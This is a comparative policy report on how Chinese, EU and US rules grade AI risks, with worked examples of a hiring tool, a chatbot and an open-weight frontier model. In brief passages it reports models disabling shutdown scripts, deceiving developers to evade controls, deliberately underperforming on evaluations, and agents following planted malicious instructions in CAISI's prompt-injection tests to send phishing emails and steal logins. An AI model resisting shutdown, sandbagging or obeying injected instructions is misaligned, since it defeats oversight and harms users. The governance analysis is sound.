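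Both companies have followed the framework. They mapped the same risk and measured the same error rate, but they had set different tolerances under "govern". NIST recommends comparisons like the one the first company made with its own staff, but warns that such baselines are hard to standardise because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. For example, the tool might reject fewer claims overall than staff do, but reject nearly all those with receipts in Turkish.

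This freedom suits a framework for organisations as different as a small clinic and a chip manufacturer. But it also means that one organisation's "high" has no fixed relation to another's, and that no NIST level corresponds to TC260's level 4.

### The generative AI profile

NIST applies the framework to particular technologies or industries through documents that it calls profiles. Its generative AI profile, from July 2024, lists twelve risks:

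| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or design tools for these weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a model states confidently |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal data, or correct guesses about it |
| Environmental impacts | Energy and other resources for training and running models |
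| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, and output that is too uniform |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, or emotional attachment to it |
| Information integrity | False or misleading material on a large scale |
| Information security | Help with hacking, and attacks on the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works or exposure of trade secrets |
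| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Child sexual abuse material and intimate images without consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Poorly vetted data, models or software from other suppliers |

The final version has 12 risks and just over 200 suggested actions. Some secondary sources say there are 13 risks, probably because they took the number from the announcement of the April 2024 draft, which mentioned 13 risks and more than 400 actions.

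In the terms used for China's system, NIST's list classifies risks but does not grade them. The list is alphabetical, so the position of CBRN weapons at the top does not indicate their severity. One of the suggested actions gives companies factors to consider when they define "risk tiers" for generative AI, including possible malicious use and harm to public safety. NIST therefore expects some companies to have tiers, but it leaves them to write their own.

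Loss of control is not on the list. NIST restricted the profile to risks already supported by evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. It also cited research in which language models gave people little more help than a search engine in planning a biological attack. Both judgements date from mid-2024. TC260's Framework 3.0 cites reports of models disabling shutdown scripts, which are the kind of evidence NIST would now have to consider.

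The profile has some legal weight in Texas under a state AI law that took effect in January 2026. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it otherwise substantially complies with the profile or a similar recognised framework.

### The revision

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) by removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. According to a notice above the framework's online text, a revision is in progress, but the 2023 version remains current.

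If NIST makes the same deletions in the generative AI profile, they will mostly affect its entries on information integrity, bias and environmental impacts. The entries on weapons and hacking should remain. The instruction does not include adding risk levels.

The revision would widen one gap with China. Framework 3.0 includes effects on society, the environment and culture among its derivative risks, and Chinese regulators treat false information as a central *anquan* problem. The American government is removing such subjects from the risks it names, while keeping those closest to catastrophic risk.

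### "High-impact AI" in federal agencies

The clearest national category with duties attached applies to the government's own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, created it in a memorandum of April 2025. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as:

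- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, credit, jobs or government services
- health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety.

An agency that uses high-impact AI must test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. It must also provide human oversight, offer people a way to appeal, and consult users and the public. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place, and they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. The category is in force, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual practices, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems.

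The high-impact category is the American category that most resembles the EU's Annex III. It covers a tool that decides which veterans get a disability payment, but not one that transcribes staff meetings. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing, much as an EU provider can argue that its system does not belong in the high-risk tier. But a private bank has no duties under the memorandum, even if it decides on loans with the same software an agency uses.

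The term is easy to confuse with the EU's "high impact capabilities", which describes the most capable models, not ordinary systems that influence decisions about people.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It is the first American statute to define catastrophic risk from frontier models and attach duties to it.

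The definition has several parts, and a risk must meet all of them. It must be foreseeable and material. A developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage or use of the model, must contribute materially to the harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Finally, the model must cause it in one of three ways:

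- by giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI uses the same two figures in its own definition of systemic risk. SB 53, however, also requires the harm to come about by one of the three routes. If a hospital's AI tool miscalculated a drug dose and killed 60 patients in one night, enough people would have died, but an honest error of this kind would probably not fit any of the routes. A chatbot that encouraged 60 separate suicides over a year would probably not meet the definition either, because the deaths would not be a single incident.

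California's law covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue.

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

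Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and these may have several tiers. California defines catastrophic risk but, like the EU's Code of Practice, lets each company set the levels below it. A large developer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

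The figure of 10^26 comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the government about training runs above that size, and set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold could have covered a specialised model for designing viruses, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. SB 53, like the EU AI Act, does not cover such a model, because it applies only to models designed for a wide range of tasks.

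*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. SB 53's definition has already spread to a bill in Congress, *The Frontier Act*, whose July 2026 text lists murder, assault, extortion, theft and evasion of control in almost the same words. Like SB 53, the bill excludes harm from information that is already public in substantially similar form. This exclusion will matter in disputes about weapons, because a model may mostly collect and explain facts that are scattered across published papers.

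### Other states and Congress

New York and Illinois have their own frontier AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's and finds that all three mainly cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

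| Category | Trigger | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI (federal agencies) | AI output is a principal basis for a significant decision or action | Testing, impact assessment, oversight, appeals | In force |
| Frontier developer (California) | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports | In force |
| Large frontier developer (California) | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework as well | In force |
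| Large frontier developer (New York) | Similar to California | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier developer (Illinois) | Set in the state's own law | Transparency, safety framework, incident reports | Enacted in 2026 |

While the states acted, the Trump administration shifted its focus from governing AI risks to winning a race against China and set out to remove regulation it considered burdensome, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A December 2025 executive order called for a single national policy framework, and the White House sent Congress recommendations for one in March 2026.

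Congress has since produced several drafts but no law. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a joint discussion draft soon after Illinois legislators passed their bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier bills by 4 December: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

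### What CAISI does

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the federal body that tests frontier models. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, although Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* credits him with creating it. The new name dropped the word "safety", and Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also asked it to look for back doors and other dangers in foreign AI.

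CAISI tests American models through voluntary agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. For Chinese models, CAISI has mostly relied on open weights, which it can download and run without the developer's help.

CAISI's best-known evaluation of Chinese AI, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with several American ones. In one set of tests, the models worked as agents in a simulated environment, and CAISI planted malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails or stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model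 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, so CAISI's parent department clearly had a commercial interest in them. But the difference is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it, and the jailbreaking studies Blablová cites found differences in the same direction. All these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about Chinese models in late 2026.

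CAISI also counted how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, and found four times as many from DeepSeek's models as from the American ones. This American evaluation grouped hacking, misuse and political content under security, much as Chinese officials do with *anquan*, although the two governments would disagree about which political answers are unsafe.

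CAISI reports its results as percentages and comparisons, not levels. Its scores do not oblige companies to do anything, and the centre still has no statute of its own. The Obernolte–Trahan draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would give it one. The Washington Examiner reports that under the draft, large developers would report accidents to CAISI, and auditors licensed by the centre would check the developers' work. IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence collect classified information about AI threats and that CAISI handle companies' risk reports and outside evaluations.

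The White House has also become much more involved in testing. In August 2026 it finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the framework ranks models by risk. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They think the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of an advanced model, would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, the United States may be closer to licensing frontier models than its published rules suggest.

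### A proposal for federal hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short policy outline from November 2026, proposes the graded scale that American policy lacks. It names no author or organisation, contains no legislative text and has no legal force. Its appeals to courage and the safety of "the American people" suggest that a politician's office or an advocacy group wrote it, but tone is weak evidence. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe has its title. The timing fits a wider shift in Congress, where Democrats were turning their attention to AI's worst harms, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported in early December.

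The outline's main complaint is that AI has "no common measuring stick", so companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. This is largely accurate. A table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows how much company policies vary. One developer, xAI, sets thresholds by scores on public benchmarks, another has only two outcomes, "low risk" and "risk identified", and a third has a scale that runs up to level 4.

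NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write a common scale within six months. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set required safeguards for each level. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check whether the safeguards match the level. They would not oversee content moderation or business decisions.

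The outline also covers military AI, which the EU AI Act leaves out. Developers of AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would have to test it independently and disclose its known risks. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil liability.

The scale is modeled on two existing systems. The Energy Department puts nuclear facilities into three hazard categories according to how far the damage from an accident could reach. Category 1 is the most hazardous, meaning an accident could have significant consequences beyond the site. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses four biosafety levels for laboratories, of which level 4 is the strictest. Work with harmless bacteria needs only level 1, while work with Ebola virus needs level 4, which requires an isolated laboratory and sealed suits or cabinets.

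Nuclear categories depend on the possible consequences of a release, however unlikely the release is. An AI scale built the same way would avoid the problem a risk matrix has with rare disasters. It would also be narrower than TC260's five levels, which have to cover everything from a wrong answer to a pandemic.

The biosafety comparison predates the proposal. Anthropic based its AI safety levels on it in 2023, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which had already urged developers and policymakers to agree on those levels or an equivalent set, and on the measures for each. The proposal's main addition is that the government would set the scale and examiners would enforce it.

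But AI is harder to grade than plutonium or a virus. A nuclear operator can measure how much radioactive material it holds, and a laboratory usually knows what a pathogen does before ordering it. A developer learns much of what a new model can do only by testing it, and new software tools can make the same model more dangerous later. Tests can also mislead, since some models have deliberately done worse when they detected an evaluation. The outline leaves most of the work of designing a scale undone, because it does not say how many levels there would be or which test results would put a model on each one.

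Six months is a short time for this, given that the EU needed about a year to draft a Code of Practice that still lets companies define their own tiers. The proposal would also need government staff with AI security expertise, both to write the scale and to work inside the companies, and Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes an urgent shortage of such staff.

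Examiners in American companies would also have no access to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, whose open-weight models Americans can download regardless of the risk level the US government assigns them.

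## Three AI systems graded under each scheme

Three hypothetical systems show how far the schemes differ: a tool that ranks job applicants, a public chatbot, and a frontier model whose weights anyone can download.

The Chinese levels are estimates, because China Briefing's account of TC260's draft standard gives no numerical cut-offs between the five levels. When the CAC announced Framework 2.0 in 2025, it described the drafters as "exploring risk grading methods" (Geopolitechs' translation). The estimates use the water company's matrix, in which a score of 5–9 means level 2, 10–14 level 3, 15–19 level 4 and 20–25 level 5. Another assessor could easily assign a level one higher or lower.

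### A tool that ranks job applicants

A supermarket chain builds a hiring tool on an existing language model. The tool reads 30,000 applications a year, scores each applicant and gives recruiters a ranked list. The recruiters decide whom to interview.

In China, the Interim Measures do not apply because the chain does not offer the tool to the public. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) notes that China has tended to write separate rules for particular uses of AI. The CAC has written none for hiring software. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, applicants can still demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them, and can refuse the decision if no human took part in it.

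Under the draft standard, the scenario is employment and the task is decision support. The main risk is discrimination. TC260's Framework 3.0 traces it partly to designers who, knowingly or not, build their own preferences into an algorithm's features and weights. The chain's tool might, for example, disadvantage mothers by marking applicants down for gaps in employment. Discrimination has a likelihood of 4 and a severity of 3, so it scores 4 × 3 = 12, which is level 3. A leak of the applications scores 2 × 3 = 6, which is level 2. The higher result counts, so the tool is level 3.

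The EU result is clearer because recruitment is on the Annex III list, which makes the tool high-risk under Article 6. The chain can't use the exemption, because scoring people from their personal data is profiling. But the high-risk duties have not started, and they won't apply to a tool already in use when they start unless its design changes significantly.

Under the NIST framework, the chain decides how much bias it will tolerate. The federal "high-impact" category would cover the tool only if a government agency used it, and California's frontier AI law does not apply. American discrimination law applies to the chain however the tool is graded.

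Changing one fact at a time gives quite different results:

- **Applications rise to 3 million a year.** The EU and US results stay the same. In China the likelihood of discrimination might go from 4 to 5, which gives 15 and level 4.
- **The tool rejects the bottom half by itself.** The Chinese estimate again rises to level 4. The tool stays in the same EU tier, although the chain will find it harder to meet the duty of human oversight.
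- **The tool only checks forklift licences in an official register.** It probably leaves the EU's high-risk tier as a narrow procedural task, by analogy with the Commission's example of a lawyer's bar membership. The Chinese estimate falls to level 2 because of the possible leak.
- **The tool infers applicants' emotions from video interviews.** The EU has banned this since February 2025. The chain goes from having no high-risk duties yet to facing a fine of up to 7% of its turnover. The Chinese draft has no level that means "forbidden", at least in China Briefing's description.

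### A public chatbot

A start-up offers a general-purpose chatbot in China, the EU and the United States. It runs on another company's mid-sized model and has 5,000 users.

The Interim Measures apply in China because the chatbot serves the public. Whether the start-up must also file depends on the public-opinion test in Article 17, which has no minimum number of users. The start-up would be wise to assume that it meets the test because the chatbot will discuss any topic, although one could argue that 5,000 people are too few to mobilise anyone. If the other company has already filed the model, the start-up may need only the lighter registration with a local office. Neither step is unusual, and according to China Briefing, companies had registered more than 700 generative AI models with the CAC by the end of 2025.

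In the EU, Article 50 requires the start-up to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to mark the chatbot's output as AI-generated. No US scheme assigns the chatbot a risk level.

Now suppose the number of users rises from 5,000 to 50 million. Article 17 leads to the same result as before, with less room for argument, and so does Article 50. The Chinese draft standard responds much more. Suppose each user has 200 conversations a year, and one conversation in 10 million contributes to a serious injury:

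- With 5,000 users there are 1 million conversations and 0.1 injuries a year, or one every ten years. A likelihood of 2 and a severity of 3 give 6, which is level 2.
- With 50 million users there are 10 billion conversations and 1,000 injuries a year. The likelihood is now 5, which gives 15 and level 4.

If the assessor rates the severity of all 1,000 injuries together instead of a typical one, severity might also be 5, which would put the chatbot at level 5. A chatbot a hundred times safer would still contribute to ten injuries a year, so its likelihood would still be 5. Grading by scale therefore identifies popular products reliably but is much worse at distinguishing which of them were made carefully.

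Other EU provisions do count users. Fifty million consumers would not trigger the AI Act's presumption about business users, but the Commission can consider them when deciding whether to designate a model as having systemic risk. The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and these duties could apply to a chatbot that searches the web.

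Changing the chatbot's personality can matter more than changing its scale, and the rules that cover such a change don't depend on a numbered level. If the start-up turns the chatbot into a virtual girlfriend, it comes within draft rules that the CAC published in December 2025. *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (贾 and 龙, 2026) explains that the draft covers services that simulate human personality and interact emotionally with the public in mainland China, and that its wording does not exclude foreign providers. California has had a law on companion chatbots since January 2026. In the EU, the start-up would have to tell users if the chatbot reads their emotions, and it could break the ban on harmful manipulation if it exploited their attachment.

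A user can also change the grade. Suppose a recruiter pastes 200 CVs into the chatbot and asks for the best ten. The start-up never intended this use, but the recruiter's employer has probably given the system a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the employer could take on the provider's duties once they apply. In China, the start-up's filing would stay the same, but the employer's hiring application would need its own level under the draft standard.

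### A frontier model that anyone can download

A developer with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model using 3 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. Tests show that the model can guide a person through a serious cyberattack and give expert-level help with a biological weapon.

The Interim Measures regulate services, and it is unclear whether publishing weights counts as providing one. A company that hosts the model as a chatbot for the Chinese public must comply, but the public-opinion test and the content tests were not designed to detect this kind of danger.

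The draft standard fits poorly too, because it grades applications, and a file of weights has no scenario or task. For example, a software firm might use the model to build a tool that looks for security holes in customers' networks, with a person approving every step. Misuse of the tool might be rated 2 for likelihood and 5 for severity. Multiplying these gives 10, which puts the tool at level 3. On the stricter reading, where the worst single rating sets the level, it is level 5. A criminal who downloads the same weights to attack a hospital has also built an application, but is very unlikely to submit it for grading.

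Framework 3.0 is more useful here because assessors can grade the risk itself. Level 5 would be easy to defend for the weapons risk because the model is highly capable, the number of downloads has no limit, and TC260 calls for prompt measures against threats to "human survival and development". But the developer would not have to do anything in particular as a result.

The training compute is 30 times the threshold in Article 51 of the EU AI Act, so the law presumes that the model has systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55. Publishing the weights does not remove these duties, because the Act's open-source exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk, as Chun and colleagues note.

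A developer that follows the Code of Practice must also place the model in its own tiers for CBRN and cyber offence. METR's sample framework defines an unacceptable tier as one where the risk would be unacceptable without adequate safety and security measures. Anyone who downloads a model with open weights can remove its safeguards, so the developer should probably judge the risk as if they were already gone. It also has to decide before release, because withdrawing the model afterwards would not remove copies already downloaded.

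NIST would advise the developer to stop if catastrophic risks are present, but the developer decides whether they are. Under California's law, the developer's compute and revenue make it a large frontier developer, so it must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. In a November 2025 version of its sample, METR marked which passages come from California's law and which come from the EU Code, so one company document could serve both.

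Next, the developer gives the model tools that let it act without supervision. The software firm's product changes from decision support to autonomous control. If likelihood rises from 2 to 3, the score is 15 and the product is level 4. The EU tier stays the same, although the model may move up a tier in the developer's own scale for cyber offence.

The change matters most under California's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An attack by a human hacker following the model's advice therefore probably falls outside the definition. Once the model can attack by itself, the risk can qualify if the possible damage is large enough. The biological risk qualified from the start because the definition also covers expert-level help with biological weapons.

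Finally, suppose a better training method produces the same dangerous abilities with less compute. At 8 × 10^25 operations, the model is no longer covered by California's law but is still above the EU threshold. At 8 × 10^24, it also loses the EU presumption and would count as a systemic-risk model only if the Commission designated it. The Chinese estimates do not change, because they do not depend on compute. The EU threshold was partly a political compromise. Chun and colleagues describe 10^25 as reportedly a middle ground between 10^24 and 10^26, the opposing demands of the European Parliament and the Commission.

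### The results

An asterisk marks an estimate, or a reading of an unclear text, that no regulator has confirmed.

| Instrument | Force | Applicant tool | Public chatbot | Downloadable frontier model | Facts that change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures | Binding | Outside | Basic duties, and probably filing or registration* | Unclear for the weights*; covered if hosted for the public | Public access, influence on opinion |
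| China: draft standard | Not binding | Level 3* | Level 2*; level 4* with 50 million users | No grade for the weights; level 3* for the security tool, level 4* if it acts alone | Scale, task, autonomy |
| China: Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Level 3* | Level 2*; level 4* with 50 million users | Level 5* for the weapons risk | Scenario, intelligence, scale |
| EU AI Act: uses | Binding, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 | High-risk | Transparency duties | No tier until someone builds a system | Purpose |
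| EU AI Act: models | Binding | Depends on the underlying model | Depends on the underlying model | Systemic risk | Compute, capability, reach |
| US: NIST framework | Voluntary | No level | No level | No level; advice to stop if risk is catastrophic | The organisation's own tolerance |
| US: high-impact AI | Binding on federal agencies | Only if an agency uses it | Only if an agency bases significant decisions on it | Only through an agency's use | Government use, effect on people |
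| California: SB 53 | Binding | Outside | Outside | Large frontier developer | Compute, revenue |

### Why the results differ

A scheme's grade can depend only on facts about the thing it grades. The number of users affects the Chinese estimates because scale is part of the risk, and training compute affects the EU and Californian results because those rules cover models. The order of the three systems also changes for this reason. The applicant tool ranks above the chatbot in the EU's pyramid of uses, while only the chatbot faces a special check under China's binding rules.

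*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) contrasts the EU, which decides most tiers in advance by listing purposes, with the NIST framework, under which an organisation measures risk in context and repeats the assessment. The supermarket chain's tool would therefore stay high-risk in the EU even if careful testing found no bias, whereas under NIST's approach that result would be a good reason to rank the risk lower. The EU's method is more predictable, but it can put a harmless system in a high tier and miss a dangerous one that is not on the list.

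The schemes also differ in whose harm they count. The EU Act protects individuals' fundamental rights, so it covers harm to a single applicant who unfairly loses a job. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes that harm because it covers only mass casualties and very large property losses. In Framework 3.0, TC260 seeks to protect the public's lawful rights and interests, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. The draft standard's five risk domains are similarly broad. But China's older protection scheme for computer systems would never put the hiring system above level 2 for harm to applicants alone, and if assessors apply the same approach to AI, discrimination will rank low. NIST counts harm to people, organisations and ecosystems, and lets the framework's users decide their relative importance.

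Companies do much of the grading under all three schemes. The start-up decides first whether its chatbot meets China's public-opinion test, and the chain would decide whether its forklift checker falls outside the EU's high-risk tier. EU law lets regulators overrule a company's decision, while Chinese regulators are still planning their system of outside checks. Nobody can overrule a company's ranking under the NIST framework unless another law gives them a reason to examine it.

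The consequences of each grade also differ. A "high-risk" grade in the EU will carry a fixed list of duties, while China's level 4 does not have one yet. The developer of the frontier model could therefore face more work under the EU's unnumbered "systemic risk" category than under level 5 of Framework 3.0.

### Law and guidance in one table

Because this table compares law with advice, it can't show which government is stricter. The mix is less of a problem for comparing how governments sort and rank risk, as long as readers can see which results carry legal duties. Dhiman makes a similar complaint about tables that match clauses of the EU Act to parts of the NIST framework, because they suggest that complying with one can stand in for complying with the other.

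A table of only the binding duties that apply to private companies in December 2026 would be much smaller. The applicant tool has no AI-specific grade that carries duties, unless it reads emotions. The chatbot has basic duties and probably a filing or registration requirement in China, and transparency duties in the EU. The frontier model has duties in the EU and California because it might cause a catastrophe, but China's generative AI rules have no clear equivalent.

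That smaller table is also biased, because it omits guidance that companies already follow. Wen Yuheng, who called Framework 3.0 a measuring stick for regulators, also told 央视新闻 that companies that voluntarily follow it can earn more trust from customers. The EU's high-risk rules are law, but the supermarket chain doesn't have to comply with them for another year.

Legislators can also give voluntary guidance legal weight and later remove it. Colorado's original AI Act recognised the NIST framework as a basis for a legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026, as Dhiman notes. For a company that had adopted the framework for that reason, its legal value would have changed without any revision by NIST.

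## How far the lists of catastrophic risks overlap

Chinese and American documents can agree on which catastrophic risks to list without agreeing on how to measure them or what to do once they reach a certain level. Food inspectors in two countries, for example, may both list salmonella in eggs, but their figures are hard to compare if one country tests hens and the other tests eggs in shops. Even if both use the same test, one country may destroy the flock after a positive result while the other only prints a warning on the box.

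Researchers have mostly compared lists of risks. The lists now overlap a good deal on weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. The tests for these risks overlap much less, and the required actions hardly overlap at all.

### Two systematic comparisons

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) covers eight government policies and 16 policies from nine AI companies. The researchers read every line without help from language models, noted each risk, and grouped the resulting 314 specific risks into 45 categories. They then counted how many of these categories each government mentions.

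| Government | Documents | Categories mentioned, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation | 23 |
| US | President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI | 20 or 16 (the paper gives both) |
| China | Five, including the Interim Measures and the safety requirements for generative AI | 23 |

The totals are similar, but the categories often differ. Only the Chinese documents mention disrupting social order, for instance, and only the American order mentions harm to workers' rights. The researchers say that all three governments share seven categories, but then list ten:

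- letting AI make decisions automatically
- letting AI run hazardous systems by itself
- professional advice in fields such as law and medicine
- unfair competition
- misrepresentation
- breaches of particular rights
- invasions of privacy
- misuse of sensitive data
- discrimination
- other crimes.

Neither weapons nor cyberattack is among them. The category closest to loss of control, "autonomous unsafe operation of systems", mainly covers putting AI in charge of something hazardous without human oversight, rather than a model resisting its operators.

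The study was unlikely to find agreement about catastrophic risks because it left out companies' frameworks for frontier models in order to cover only rules comparable with legal prohibitions. Its counts also mix law with commentary, and only seven of the EU's 23 categories carry mandatory requirements in the AI Act.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects that China and the United States could discuss. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024 and read them in the original languages. They tagged 430 passages by risk and governance method, using categories adapted from AGORA. Two of the researchers then separately rated the overlap on each topic and settled their disagreements by discussion.

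| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Systems that fail in unusual conditions; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
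| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

China and the US agree most about ordinary product quality. Catastrophic risks fall under "dangerous capabilities", where the overlap is only moderate. Overlap on risk assessments is weak, which is a problem for anyone hoping for a common scale, because risk levels come from those assessments. Siddiqui and colleagues don't explain this weak overlap, because they discuss only the topics with strong or moderate overlap.

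Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese passages in the study's sample but only 22 of the 189 American ones, so the results partly reflect a comparison of Chinese companies with the American government. The study also gives no statistic for how often the raters agreed, and it notes that shared concerns aren't necessarily the most useful ones to discuss.

Both studies are also out of date. They relied heavily on Biden's order, which is no longer in force, and they predate all three versions of TC260's framework. Chinese standards plans covered frontier risks by early 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. A repeat of Siddiqui and colleagues' study would probably find more about catastrophic risk on the Chinese side and less on the American side. It would miss California's SB 53, because the original excluded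 state and provincial rules.

### Weapons

Chinese officials mostly treat AI-assisted weapons as a problem of dangerous knowledge. TC260's Framework 2.0, for example, tells developers to keep such knowledge out of training data. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a later Chinese government white paper on arms control mentioned AI's use with dual-use chemicals, but not its other possible uses for CBRN weapons.

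Chinese testers have followed the same approach. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, included hazardous chemicals in its 2024 safety benchmark, which a model fails by producing forbidden text. Siddiqui and colleagues found that hazardous chemicals were among more than 20 items in the benchmark and were grouped with gambling and pornography.

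American officials and companies usually ask how much a model adds to what a person could do with the internet alone. Suppose 40 beginners try to plan the steps for making a toxin using only a search engine, and four succeed. Another 40 also use a model, and 12 succeed, which triples the success rate from 10% to 30%. The same model might still get a perfect score on a content test by refusing all 100 openly dangerous questions. The test would miss the help the beginners got because they asked harmless-looking questions about laboratory technique.

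The two methods can also overstate a risk. For example, a chatbot that repeats a paragraph from a school chemistry book might fail the content test although it gives a would-be attacker nothing new.

The thresholds differ too. SB 53 counts a weapons risk as catastrophic only if the model gives expert-level help and the potential harm reaches a set minimum, while TC260's five levels have no cut-off specific to weapons. TC260's method depends partly on likelihood, but CAICT (2026) acknowledges in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* that companies can hardly calculate the probability of someone using AI for biological or chemical weapons. American companies avoid part of this problem by basing their thresholds on what a model can do.

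In May 2025, a threshold like this led the US company Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Anthropic set the threshold, ran the tests and chose the safeguards itself. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the next step also depends on tiers the developer defines, while TC260 does not specify a measure for when a model reaches a given level of weapons capability.

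### Cyberattack

The official descriptions of cyberattack are closer. TC260's Framework 3.0 and the EU's Code both cover attacks by people using AI and attacks by AI agents acting alone. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only attacks by agents acting alone, so TC260 is closer to the EU here than California is.

Testers can also measure a model's hacking ability more directly than its skill with weapons. They can build a copy of a company's network and count how many stages of an attack the model completes, without endangering anyone. TC260 cites such tests as evidence, so its drafters and American developers look at similar experiments, but they have no common pass mark.

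Some Chinese tests measure safeguards (whether a model will help an attacker) rather than capabilities (how much damage its help could do). Concordia AI describes tests by a state-affiliated think tank, which found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. A weak model that never refuses may be less dangerous than a very strong one that refuses 95% of the time, because an attacker can keep asking until the strong model complies.

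Both governments worry about more than criminals. Siddiqui and colleagues note that an American order restricting investment in China cited concern about improving the cyber abilities of "countries of concern". American officials could therefore worry that either a criminal gang or the Chinese state might use the same model. Beijing is likely to share only the worry about gangs.

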